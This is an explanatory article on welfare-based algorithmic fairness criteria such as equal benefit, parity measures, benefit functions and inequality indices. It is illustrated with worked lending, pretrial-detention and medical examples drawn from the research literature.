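# Algorithmic fairness as equal benefit across groups: welfare-based criteria and how to apply them

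## Benefits, losses and groups: the ideas needed

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions, such as those about loans, job interviews and pretrial detention, treat people. Most criteria compare rates across groups, such as the shares of women and men whom a bank approves for loans. Welfare-based fairness criteria instead compare how much good or harm the decisions do to people. The simplest of these, equal benefit, holds when the average benefit is the same in every group.

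Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, the Blues and the Greens, and approves 50 from each. Of the approved Blues, 45 repay and 5 default. Of the approved Greens, 30 repay and 20 default. Suppose also that credit scores change by the amounts used in a lending simulation in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018). A repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points, a default lowers it by 150, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. The Blues gain 45 × 75 − 5 × 150 = 2,625 points, or an average of 26.25 per applicant. The Greens lose 750 points, or an average of 7.5 per applicant. The approval rates are identical, but the Greens would have had higher credit scores on average if the bank had made no loans.

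Liu and colleagues found the same pattern as in those imaginary head counts when they used real credit scores. They took 301,536 TransUnion scores from 2003, estimated how likely Black and white borrowers at each score were to repay, and let a simulated bank maximise its profit under various rules. A borrower gains on average once the chance of repayment exceeds two thirds (the point where 75p = 150(1 − p)). The bank requires a higher chance because a default costs it more than a repaid loan earns. If a default costs four times the profit on a repaid loan, the bank requires a chance above 80 per cent. If it must also approve both groups at the same rate, it approves fewer white applicants than it would like, all of them still above 80 per cent, so the white group's average score rises. To match that rate, it has to go so far down the list of Black applicants that the Black group's average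 score falls. When a default costs ten times the profit, this harm disappears because the bank lends so sparingly that equal rates never push it that far down the list.

Approval is also only part of what a borrower gets, since two people can pay different prices for the same loan. The working paper *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) studied US mortgages and found that fintech lenders did not discriminate in approving loans, though approval rates could still differ between groups. Yet minority borrowers paid on average 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) more in interest on first-purchase mortgages. The published version (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) estimated that such rate differences cost Latinx and Black borrowers over $450 million a year compared with others of equivalent risk.

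So the question of equal benefit is how much each group gains or loses by an algorithm's decisions, and whether the amounts are the same. Write b for one person's benefit, A for the person's group and E for an average. Equal benefit is then

$$E[b \mid A=a] = E[b \mid A=a'] \quad \text{for every pair of groups } a, a'.$$

In *Protecting the Protected Group*, Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019) state this condition for a bank and a regulator and call it "Welfare-Equalizing". The bank may maximise its revenue, but only among decision rules that give both groups the same average utility. Whether a decision rule meets the condition depends on b, which comes from a benefit function that gives each person a number for how good the decision is for them.

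### Predictions, decisions and true labels

A lending algorithm usually works in two steps. A model produces a prediction, for instance a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the applicant's chance of repaying. A rule then turns the prediction into a decision D, typically by approving everyone whose score reaches a cutoff (D = 1) and refusing everyone else (D = 0). The true label Y is the outcome being predicted, here 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) distinguish prediction, decision and label in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. The distinction matters because the same scores with a different cutoff give different decisions, and the decisions are what affect people. Where a classifier outputs only 0 or 1, prediction and decision coincide.

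Decision and label together give four possible outcomes:

| | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (D = 1) | true positive | false positive |
| Refused (D = 0) | false negative | true negative |

Among people who would default, the false positive rate is the share who are approved for a loan. Among people who would repay, the false negative rate is the share who are refused, and the true positive rate is the share who are approved.

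Label 1 is the favourable outcome throughout. Work on criminal justice often uses label 1 for re-arrest instead, so a "false positive" is someone wrongly marked as dangerous. Under the convention used here, the same person is a false negative, someone who deserved release but was denied it. Readers should therefore check which convention each paper uses before comparing error rates.

The bottom row of the table also poses a practical problem, because a bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether that applicant would have repaid. Its data may therefore cover only the people it approved, which Mitchell and colleagues call the problem of selective labels. The definitions below assume that true labels are known, which is a much safer assumption in theory than in practice.

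The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose true label is favourable, P(Y = 1 | A = a). If 70 per cent of one group's applicants would repay and 50 per cent of another's would, their base rates are 70 and 50 per cent. A gap between base rates may be real and still result from past mistreatment. In *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, Ramnarayan (2018) gives this possibility as a reason not to treat current base rates as the best guide to who should get what. The gap may also come from bad measurement. For example, re-arrest is a common stand-in for crime, so a group that the police arrest more readily for the same conduct will look more criminal in the data.

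Groups usually follow a characteristic such as race or gender, and in credit, employment and housing the law specifies which characteristics count. Combinations matter too, since an algorithm can serve Black women badly even when its average results for women and for Black people look tolerable. Lenders generally keep these characteristics out of their models, but *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) notes that underwriting models without them can still favour certain groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) attributes this to other features that predict the missing one. Whoever checks an algorithm for equal benefit therefore needs to know each person's group, A, even if the algorithm doesn't use it.

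### Five parity criteria

Each of these criteria compares one rate or average across groups, and its formula must hold for every pair of groups a and a′.

Demographic parity means that the bank approves the same share of every group:

$$P(D=1 \mid A=a) = P(D=1 \mid A=a').$$

The Blues and the Greens satisfied demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues object that a bank can meet this criterion by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in another, as long as the percentages match. This can happen without any ill will when there is little data on one group. They also object that even a perfect predictor violates the criterion when base rates differ. Looking at decisions alone still makes sense in some settings. Mitchell and colleagues mention decisions that everyone prefers regardless of their label, such as admission to college, and cases where the labels are too poorly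 measured to rely on.

Equal opportunity means that, among the people who would repay, the same share gets a loan in every group:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, A=a').$$

Equalised odds extends this to people who would default, so that anyone with a given true label has the same chance of approval whatever their group:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=a') \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

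Both come from Hardt and colleagues, and a perfect predictor always satisfies both.

Neither guarantees that deserving people in different groups end up equally well off, even if a loan is worth the same to all of them. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz, 2025) shows this with two lenders. Suppose each lender refuses 20 per cent of the applicants who would repay, among both the Blues and the Greens, so that each satisfies equal opportunity. For the Blues, the lenders built separate models whose errors are independent, so only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of deserving Blues are refused by both. For the Greens, both lenders bought the same model from a third party and refuse the same applicants, so 20 per cent of deserving Greens can't get a loan from either, a disparity that an audit of one lender alone would miss.

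Predictive parity means that, among the people approved, the same share would repay in every group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid D=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid D=1, A=a').$$

The Blues, at 90 per cent, and the Greens, at 60 per cent, fail this criterion badly. It groups people by the bank's decision, which the bank knows at the time, and excludes those the bank refused.

Risk parity means that the model's average prediction loss is the same in every group:

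$$E[\ell(D,Y) \mid A=a] = E[\ell(D,Y) \mid A=a'].$$

Here ℓ is a loss function, which penalises wrong predictions, and the average on each side is the group risk. If the penalty is 1 for any error and 0 otherwise, group risk is the share of decisions that are wrong. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) gives face recognition as an example. The US standards institute NIST found that systems misidentified Black people 5 to 10 times as often as white people, a comparison that implicitly uses risk parity as the measure of fairness. According to *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a common cause of such gaps is that ordinary training minimises a loss that gives most of the weight to majority groups.

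"Loss" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. A prediction loss measures the model's errors, while welfare-based criteria require a measure of what the applicant loses. The two can differ. The simple 0-or-1 prediction loss gives the same penalty for lending to someone who will default as for refusing someone who would have repaid, although only the first applicant receives the money.

The parity criteria are more closely related to equal benefit than their formulas suggest. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) argues that every standard parity criterion already contains a measure of benefit, a view about who has a claim to it, and a demand for equality. Ben-Porat and colleagues derive two of these criteria from equal benefit. If every approval counts as one unit of benefit, equal benefit becomes demographic parity. If only approvals of people who would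 repay count, scaled by the group's base rate, it becomes equal opportunity. On this view, requiring equal opportunity in lending assumes that a loan is worth the same to every borrower who would repay it. That assumption may be reasonable, but it is easy to make without noticing.

### Ten people and two classifiers

*A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) contains a small example to which all of these ideas can be applied. Ten people belong to three groups, of two, four and four members. Two classifiers, C1 and C2, decide who gets a favourable outcome, such as a loan.

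| Person | Group | True label | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each classifier approves five people, which is also the number who deserve it. They spread the approvals differently:

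| Approval rate | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| C2 | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

C1 satisfies demographic parity and C2 does not. A defender of C2 could reply that its approval rates of 50, 25 and 75 per cent match the base rates of the three groups, so it approves more people where more people deserve it. Both positions look weaker when we check the individual decisions in each row. In group 1, C2 approves the person who would default and refuses the one who would repay. In group 2, C1 approves two people who would not repay and refuses person 4, the only member who would. C2 also refuses person 4. An approval rate does not show which members of a group were approved, so it cannot show what the approvals were worth to them.

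### Where the approach came from

Speicher and colleagues use the example to ask which classifier is more unfair, a question that parity criteria cannot answer. Both classifiers have unequal false positive and false negative rates across the groups, so both are unfair by that standard, and a condition such as equalised odds is either met or not. People who build these systems often need a ranking, because several fairness conditions cannot all hold at once and they must choose among imperfect options.

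Economists had long faced a similar problem with incomes. No country has perfectly equal incomes, but it is still useful to know which of two countries is less equal, so economists developed inequality indices such as those of Gini, Theil and Atkinson. An inequality index is a number that is zero when everyone has the same amount and grows as the amounts become more unequal. Speicher and colleagues brought these indices to machine learning in 2018, replacing income with the benefit each person receives from an algorithm. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, brought over a second tool from economics, the social welfare function, which ranks distributions of benefit from better to worse. Their title refers to the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose between social arrangements as if they did not know which person in them they would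 be.

It is debatable how far this is from the older criteria. Ben-Porat and colleagues treat demographic parity and equal opportunity as special cases of the welfare approach. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, conclude that the two traditions are fundamentally different, because the usual definitions compare statistics across groups fixed in advance, whereas someone behind the veil of ignorance does not yet know which group they will belong to. The two claims are compatible, because reasoning as if one could be anyone is much more specific than comparing average utilities between groups.

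The tools that arrived in 2018 also answer different questions, and Heidari and colleagues have a neat example of how they come apart. Four models hand out benefits to the same five people:

| Model | Benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 4 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 4 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 5 |

A is better than B because the total is the same and A shares it equally. C is better than D for the same reason. By equality alone, A is also better than D, yet under D four of the five people are clearly better off and the fifth loses only 0.02. D also scores better on Heidari and colleagues' measures, and it is hard to imagine many people behind the veil choosing A. Comparing A with C shows the problem with using equality alone even more clearly, because an inequality index gives both models a score of zero even though everyone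 is better off under C.

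## Deciding what counts as a benefit, and for whom

Heidari and colleagues could compare models A to D because the benefit numbers were already given. Anyone applying the criterion to a real algorithm has to produce them, and the choices they make in doing so can reverse the result.

### Whose point of view

Suppose a court uses an algorithm to decide which defendants to release before trial. Decision 1 is release, and label 1 means that the defendant would commit no crime while free. Defendants want release whatever their label. Society wants the court to release safe defendants and detain dangerous ones, though Speicher and colleagues note that people may consider one kind of mistake worse than the other. A judge whom the public blames only for crimes by released defendants loses nothing by detaining a safe person.

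Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, separate these views with two variables. Merit is what the decision-maker cares about and the algorithm predicts, such as reoffending or a worker's productivity. The outcome is what the person affected by the decision cares about, such as days in jail or income. They object that criteria like predictive parity compare people by merit alone. If a firm could tell perfectly who was productive and hired exactly those people, its hiring would satisfy predictive parity, however unequal the resulting incomes.

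*Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* (Kasy, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary firm that automates promotions. The algorithm predicts that Lakisha is likely to have children and that Jamal is likely to look after elderly relatives, so the firm promotes neither. An economist then testifies that the system is unbiased because it maximises profit as intended, but does not address what Lakisha and Jamal lost.

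Equal benefit is judged from the standpoint of the person subject to the decision, so a dangerous defendant who goes free counts as having benefited. Many readers will find that hard to accept, but the interests of potential victims can enter the decision separately. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) defines separate utilities for the decision-maker, the people subject to the decision, and a social planner who considers how those people's utility is distributed across groups. Keeping the three separate lets everyone see how much profit or public safety would be lost by making the distribution more equal. Kasy also mentions a weighted average of personal welfare and the decision-maker's profit, which is simpler but hides that trade-off in the weights.

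### Numbers for the four outcomes

Each combination of decision and label now needs a value. Speicher and colleagues show that the familiar parity criteria correspond to different values, where each criterion holds if the average is the same in every group:

| Criterion | True positive | True negative | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Demographic parity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
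| Equal false positive rates | – | 1 | 0 | – |
| Equal false negative rates (equal opportunity) | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| Equal false discovery rates (predictive parity) | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| Equal false omission rates | – | 1 | – | 0 |
| Individual benefit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A dash means the average excludes those people. The false discovery rate is the share of approved people who would default, and the false omission rate is the share of refused people who would have repaid.

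In the false positive column, a borrower who receives a loan and will default on it has a benefit of 0 under accuracy parity, 1 under demographic parity and 2 in the last row. For some purposes this difference doesn't matter, since equal shares of correct refusals imply equal shares of wrong approvals. But the accuracy row is an odd description of what borrowers gain, because it gives the same benefit to someone who wrongly received a loan and someone who was wrongly denied one.

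The last row is Speicher and colleagues' own proposal. It compares what a person receives with what the person deserves:

$$b = D - Y + 1.$$

People who get the decision they deserve have a benefit of 1, people who get an undeserved approval have 2, and people who deserved approval but met with refusal have 0. Adding 1 keeps every value at zero or above, as many inequality indices require. For the ten people and two classifiers, the benefits are:

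| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Benefit under C1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Benefit under C2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both classifiers hand out 10 units in total. Under C1, the averages of the three groups are 1, 1.25 and 0.75. Under C2, every group averages exactly 1. So C2 satisfies equal benefit and C1 does not, which is the opposite of the result when an approval counts as one unit for everybody. The reason is visible if we average the formula over a group:

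$$E[b \mid A=a] = P(D=1 \mid A=a) - P(Y=1 \mid A=a) + 1.$$

A group's average depends only on the gap between its approval rate and its base rate. Under C2, that gap is zero in every group. In group 1, C2's two wrong decisions cancel out.

The formula also gives the same benefit to a person who deserves a loan and gets one as to a person who doesn't deserve one and is refused, even though only the first receives money. It therefore measures how people are treated relative to what they deserve. Someone who doubts that the label records what people deserve has little reason to use the formula.

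Other values are easy to accommodate. Heidari and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no decisions, any four values can be written as

$$b = c_Y D + d_Y.$$

Here d is the benefit a person with label Y has after a refusal, and c is what approval adds. Each of the two labels has its own c and d, so the four constants are just enough to match the benefits for the four combinations of label and decision. For the individual benefit, approval adds 1 for everyone, and the benefit after a refusal is 0 for people who deserve approval and 1 for the rest. In an experiment with data from COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending, Heidari and colleagues used 0 for a false negative, 1 for either correct decision and 1.5 for a false positive. An undeserved favourable decision then adds only half as much as a deserved one. Linearity helps later, when the benefit is used in training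 a model.

### What is at stake for each person

Heidari and colleagues want the false positive to have the highest value of the four outcomes, because that person gets more than they deserve. The credit scores in Liu and colleagues' lending simulation imply that it has the lowest value, since a false positive is a borrower who defaults, and only a default lowers the score. Which order is right depends on whether the loan was worth the damage to the borrower's credit score, which can't be determined from a table of correct and incorrect decisions.

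In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck, Loi and Heitz imagine a hospital that chooses which cancer patients receive a new drug. The drug cures everyone who takes it, but some patients suffer severe side effects. Over the next year, a patient loses 0 years of healthy life if cured without side effects, 0.4 if untreated, and 0.8 if cured with side effects. A patient whose chance of avoiding side effects is p therefore has an expected loss of 0.8(1 − p) with the drug. This is no worse than the 0.4 lost without treatment only if p is at least 0.5, so the hospital treats patients above that level.

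Suppose side effects are more common in a minority group, so the hospital treats fewer of its members. To reach demographic parity, it must treat minority patients with p below 0.5, or withhold the drug from majority patients who would gain from it. A minority patient with p = 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.56 with the drug and 0.4 without it, so treating that patient to equalize treatment rates makes them worse off.

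Blandin and Kash (2023), in *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities*, trace such cases to the assumption that a positive prediction is always good for the person. They prefer to set a minimum benefit that counts as a good outcome and compare the share of each group that reaches it, because a few extreme values can dominate an average. However, someone who barely reaches the minimum then counts the same as someone far above it.

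A yes-or-no measure of benefit also misses differences in size. *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness* (Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2025) shows this with an artificial data set of 48,842 loan applicants, about a third of them women, with salaries around $50,000 and base requests around $500,000. Applicants merit approval if their base request is at most ten times their salary, and half of the men and half of the women meet this test. Women then ask for another $50,000, which does not affect whether they merit approval. Approving half of each group therefore gives women about $25,000 more per applicant than men.

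Pichler and colleagues use a "happiness" function, which can be any number computed from a person's features, group, label and decision. Here it is the size of the loan if approved and zero if refused. A classifier counts as fair if the two groups' average happiness differs by no more than a chosen tolerance. To achieve this, they keep the trained model as it is and randomly change some of its decisions, with a separate probability for each combination of group and original decision. Accuracy and average happiness are both linear in these probabilities, so finding the most accurate fair rule is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Each experiment took less than three minutes.

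The unadjusted classifier was right 83.3 per cent of the time. Enforcing equalised odds lowered accuracy to about 79.5 per cent and widened the funding gap to $25,384. Demographic parity also widened the gap, and equal accuracy left it unchanged. Constraining the loan amounts directly closed the gap and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

This is good evidence that the usual criteria can miss an inequality in amounts, although the data set was designed to contain one. It is less clear whether the remedy is fair. The adjustment changes who gets a loan but not how much they ask for, so equal funding requires an approval rate about a tenth higher for men than for women. If women ask for more because they have smaller savings, equal dollars are a poor measure of equal benefit. In another experiment, Pichler and colleagues measured benefit as a loan's estimated return minus interest,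 which is closer to what the loan is worth. No method completely closed the gap in that measure on the test data.

The same decision can also matter more to one person than to another. As Gupta and colleagues point out, refusing a qualified applicant may do more harm to someone from a disadvantaged group, who often has fewer alternatives. Suppose a wrongful refusal lowers a Blue applicant's welfare by 1 unit and a Green applicant's by 2, and a bank wrongly refuses 20 per cent of the qualified applicants in each group. The bank satisfies equal opportunity, but qualified Greens lose 0.4 units on average and qualified Blues 0.2. The bank could equalise the losses by halving the wrongful refusal rate for Greens or doubling it for Blues.

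### Who has an equal claim

That comparison covered only deserving applicants. Baumann and colleagues call the trait behind such a restriction the claim differentiator: people who share the same value of it have the same moral claim to the benefit. If J is that trait, equal benefit becomes

$$E[b \mid J=j, A=a] = E[b \mid J=j, A=a'].$$

If everyone has the same claim, J drops out and the comparison covers whole groups. If only people who would repay have a claim, J is the true label Y, and the comparison covers those with Y = 1. The dashes in the table of benefit values likewise mark people excluded from the comparison.

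This explains why equal opportunity seems to need no benefit values. If a deserving applicant's benefit is v after a refusal and w after an approval, the average benefit among deserving applicants is v + (w − v) × the true positive rate. As long as w and v differ and each is the same in every group, equal averages require equal true positive rates, whatever the numbers. The values matter once they differ between groups, as in the example of the Blues and Greens. For predictive parity, J is the decision itself, which is harder to defend as a source of moral claims because the bank creates the claim by approving the applicant.

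Equal opportunity in lending therefore assumes that people who would default have no claim and that their outcomes can be ignored. In the cancer example, a similar rule would restrict the comparison to patients who would have no side effects. Baumann and colleagues see no reason for this restriction, since being prone to side effects doesn't make anyone less deserving of a cure.

Philosophers disagree about what justifies a difference in benefits. As Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) explain in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, luck egalitarians accept only inequalities that result from people's choices, while others want benefits to follow desert, which can include urgent need. For luck egalitarians, repayment is a questionable basis for claims to credit, because the ability to repay depends partly on luck. Hertweck and colleagues add that no real system achieves the ideal distribution,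 whichever it is, and that group criteria are best understood as checks on whether departures from the ideal fall more heavily on some groups. The individual benefit fits this reading well because it is 1 exactly when a person gets what the label implies they deserve.

Some criteria define a claim without judging desert. Blandin and Kash call someone qualified if some available decision would be good for both that person and the decision-maker. A skilled job applicant qualifies because hiring them helps the employer too. Plecko and Bareinboim proposed benefit fairness in 2023, and *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) adopts it. The criterion requires that people who would gain equally from a treatment be about equally likely to get it, whatever their group. Under this rule, a patient whom a drug would harm has no claim to receive it.

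### The decision alone or the whole population

Everything so far concerns what people get from one algorithm. Kasy and Abebe object that this ignores what people already have. They ask how the algorithm changes the distribution of welfare across the whole population, including people it never assesses.

One of their examples is an employer who receives a subsidy for hiring members of a disadvantaged group. The population consists of four equally sized types. Advantaged people start with a welfare of 1 and disadvantaged people with 0, and a job adds 1 to anyone's welfare. With the subsidy, the employer hires every productive person and the unproductive members of the disadvantaged group. Without it, the employer hires only productive people.

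| Type | Welfare with the subsidy | Welfare without it |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, productive | 2 | 2 |
| Advantaged, unproductive | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, productive | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, unproductive | 1 | 0 |

Abolishing the subsidy achieves predictive parity, because everyone the employer hires is now productive, but it also doubles the difference between the groups' average welfare, from 0.5 to 1. Equal benefit in the narrow sense, which counts only a job as a benefit, is as misleading as predictive parity here. Without the subsidy, each group gets an average benefit of 0.5, so the groups look equal.

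Kasy and Abebe find a similar pattern in the COMPAS data. They estimated how a high risk score affects time in jail, then simulated jail time under three sets of scores: the actual scores, adjusted scores that were a point lower for Black defendants and a point higher for white defendants, and scores that predicted reoffending perfectly. Black defendants spent an estimated 23 days longer in jail on average than white defendants under the actual scores, and about 12 days longer under the adjusted ones. Perfect prediction achieved predictive parity but left the difference at 23 days. It also made jail time much more unequal among individuals, raising the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles) from 25 days to 60. These figures depend on the strong assumption that defendants with the same recorded features received high or low scores as if by chance.

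*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) takes the narrower view, counting only the utility that people gain or lose through the decisions. A bank can reasonably be held responsible for how its loans affect applicants, but it did not cause most of the inequality among them and often cannot observe it. If every lender, employer and landlord tried to compensate for the same disadvantage separately, nobody would know the total compensation. The wider view is also harder to apply. Estimating how a decision affects people requires comparing people with the same features who received different decisions, and Kasy acknowledges that an algorithm with a fixed cutoff produces no such cases.

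These are good reasons for a lender to start with the narrow measure. They are much weaker for a government running a welfare programme, which is meant to change the wider distribution. Both should choose deliberately, because existing advantages can enter a benefit function unnoticed. In one experiment, Pichler and colleagues set happiness to 100 for a prediction of high income, minus the person's weekly working hours. Predictions don't change those hours, so equalising happiness means giving more favourable predictions to the group that works longer. Whether that is an error or a legitimate correction depends on which view one takes.

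Kasy and Abebe ask auditors to decide, before calculating anything, which outcome matters to people, how to measure welfare or inequality, and which population to include. In a later review, Kasy asks whether a measure of social welfare should include only citizens or also future generations and animals.

### Where the values come from

*A Justice-Based Framework* defines utility as what people have reason to desire and leaves experts and stakeholders to find a measure of it. In lending, money is an obvious measure. Kasy and Abebe describe economists' standard approach of finding the sum of money that a person would value as much as the favourable decision. Since a poor person may name a small sum for something they badly need, this approach also requires a judgement about how much an extra dollar is worth to different people.

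Jail has no market price, so the legal scholars Mayson and Stevenson asked people directly how they weigh its harm against that of crime. *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* describes their method, relative harm valuation, in which respondents choose between being the victim of a particular crime and spending a particular time in jail. The answers imply that preventing crime cannot justify current rates of pretrial detention. For a benefit function, the survey provides a common scale for the harms of detention and crime, which the four-outcome table lacks.

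The method leaves out harm to anyone other than the person directly affected, such as a detainee's children, as the criminal justice publication Inquest notes. A related survey by Bambauer and Roth found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, though Mayson and Stevenson found no such difference. If the difference is real, detention is worse for women than for men by their own valuation, and using a single value for both would understate what women lose.

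Other researchers ask stakeholders about fairness itself. According to *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019), people often cannot state a general principle of fairness but can recognise unfairness in a particular case. The paper's method therefore has stakeholders compare pairs of individuals and turns their answers into constraints on the model. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) combines an interactive display with an interview about why each person made their choices.

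Polls suggest that such exercises will rarely produce agreement. *Learning to be Fair* (2021) asked a representative sample of Americans how to allocate free rides to court, which help people avoid jail for missing an appointment. The great majority were willing to prevent somewhat fewer jailings to give more rides to Black clients, but they differed widely on how large this trade-off should be, and their differences did not follow the usual group lines. In a similar poll, *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) found that the most popular policy matched the racial make-up of the population, but many respondents preferred something else. The paper treats the answers as only one input into policy. These polls measure how people want benefits shared, but one still needs to know how much a ride is worth to the person who gets it.

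### Biased labels and guessed values

Even well-chosen values give wrong results if the labels are wrong. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a widely used American health-care algorithm that was meant to find patients with high needs. The algorithm used the cost of care as a stand-in for need, so fewer Black patients received the extra support they needed.

The individual benefit would hide part of this harm. Suppose a patient needs extra care but has label 0 because past spending was low. If the algorithm turns the patient down, the formula treats this as a correct refusal and gives a benefit of 1, when the true value is 0. If it selects the patient, the formula gives 2 instead of 1. Each such label overstates the benefit by 1. If 10 per cent of a group are mislabelled in this way, the group's average benefit comes out 0.1 too high, so the group whose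 needs are recorded least accurately looks better treated than it is.

A decision can also create the label that seems to justify it. Blandin and Kash consider people who will reoffend only if a court sends them to prison. If the court predicts that they will reoffend and imprisons them, they do reoffend, and the records make it look as if they never deserved leniency. Blandin and Kash's definition of a qualified person avoids this problem because it depends on what would have happened under a different decision. But the definition is hard to apply, because nobody observes what would have happened.

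Guessing the values of outcomes can do as much damage as using bad labels. In the cancer example, suppose a cure with side effects means losing 0.6 years of healthy life instead of 0.8. Treatment is then worthwhile for anyone with at least a one-in-three chance of avoiding side effects, and some of the extra treatments that seemed to harm minority patients now help them.

The ten-person example is just as sensitive to the values chosen. If an undeserved approval is worth 1.5, as in Heidari and colleagues' experiment, instead of 2, the group averages under C2 change from 1, 1 and 1 to 0.75, 0.875 and 0.875. C2 then no longer satisfies equal benefit, although its decisions have not changed. A claim that an algorithm benefits all groups equally therefore means little unless it comes with the values used to calculate it, and a careful auditor will repeat the calculation with other plausible values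 before relying on the result.

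## Choosing an index of inequality

Once everyone has a benefit value, an auditor needs an index to measure how unequal the values are, and there are many to choose from. *Fairboard* (2026) uses seven, including the Gini, Atkinson, Hoover and Theil indices, to measure how evenly healthcare models perform across patients. Two indices can rank the same pair of algorithms differently by inequality, so an auditor needs a reason to choose one over another. Economists approach this choice by listing the properties an index should have and working out which formulas have them.

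### What to ask of an index

Anonymity means that the index doesn't depend on who gets which benefit. If Ann gets 0 and Ben gets 2, the index is the same as if they swapped. This seems right for individuals, since nobody's loss should count for less than anyone else's. But if three people get 0 and three get 2, the index is also the same whether the three who get 0 are all Greens or a mixture of Blues and Greens. The auditor has to account for group membership separately, by comparing group averages or splitting the index by group.

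Population invariance means that copying the whole population leaves the index unchanged, so benefits of (1, 3) are as unequal as (1, 1, 3, 3). This property is needed to compare inequality at a bank branch that has 500 applicants with inequality at one that has 50,000. It also means that the index does not show how many people an algorithm harmed.

An index should also be zero when everyone has the same benefit, whether the benefits are (1, 1) or (5, 5). This requirement is hard to dispute, but a zero doesn't mean that people are doing well, as models A and C showed.

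The transfer principle, or Pigou–Dalton principle, requires the index to fall when benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their order. For example, moving one unit from the third person to the first turns (1, 2, 6) into (2, 2, 5), so the index should fall. The principle is convincing for the individual benefit, b = D − Y + 1, because correcting one wrong refusal and one wrong approval turns (0, 2) into (1, 1). It is less convincing if the benefit ignores what people deserve. If the benefit is the size of a loan, the index also falls when a lender moves $10,000 from someone who would repay to someone with a much smaller loan who would default.

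Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, report another objection from the economists Chateauneuf and Moyes. A transfer between two people can widen the gap between one of them and somebody else. If one unit moves from the third person to the first, (1, 1, 5) becomes (2, 1, 4), and the first two people are no longer equal. Chateauneuf and Moyes therefore consider only transfers in which everyone above some level gives an equal share and everyone below a lower level receives one. Any index that satisfies the transfer principle also passes this weaker test, so the objection doesn't rule out any of the indices below.

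Scale invariance means that multiplying every benefit by the same positive number does not change the index, so (1, 3) is as unequal as (10, 30). An auditor who measures benefit in money needs this property, or converting dollars to yen would change the result. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020), which measures inequality among users in tests of new product features, treats it as an advantage because it allows comparisons between periods of different lengths. Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, describes an alternative, translation invariance, which means that adding the same amount to every benefit does not change the index, so (1, 3) is as unequal as (11, 13). Scale invariance makes sense if a benefit of zero has a natural meaning, such as getting no loan. It is harder to defend for the individual benefit, where a wrong refusal has the value zero only because the formula adds 1.

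An index is subgroup decomposable if its value for the whole population equals the inequality between group averages plus a weighted sum of the inequality within each group. Suppose one group has benefits of (1, 3) and another has a single member with 2. Both groups average 2, so all the inequality is within the first group. Decomposability is the most useful property for measuring how much of an algorithm's inequality is between groups, but it isn't needed if only inequality among individuals matters.

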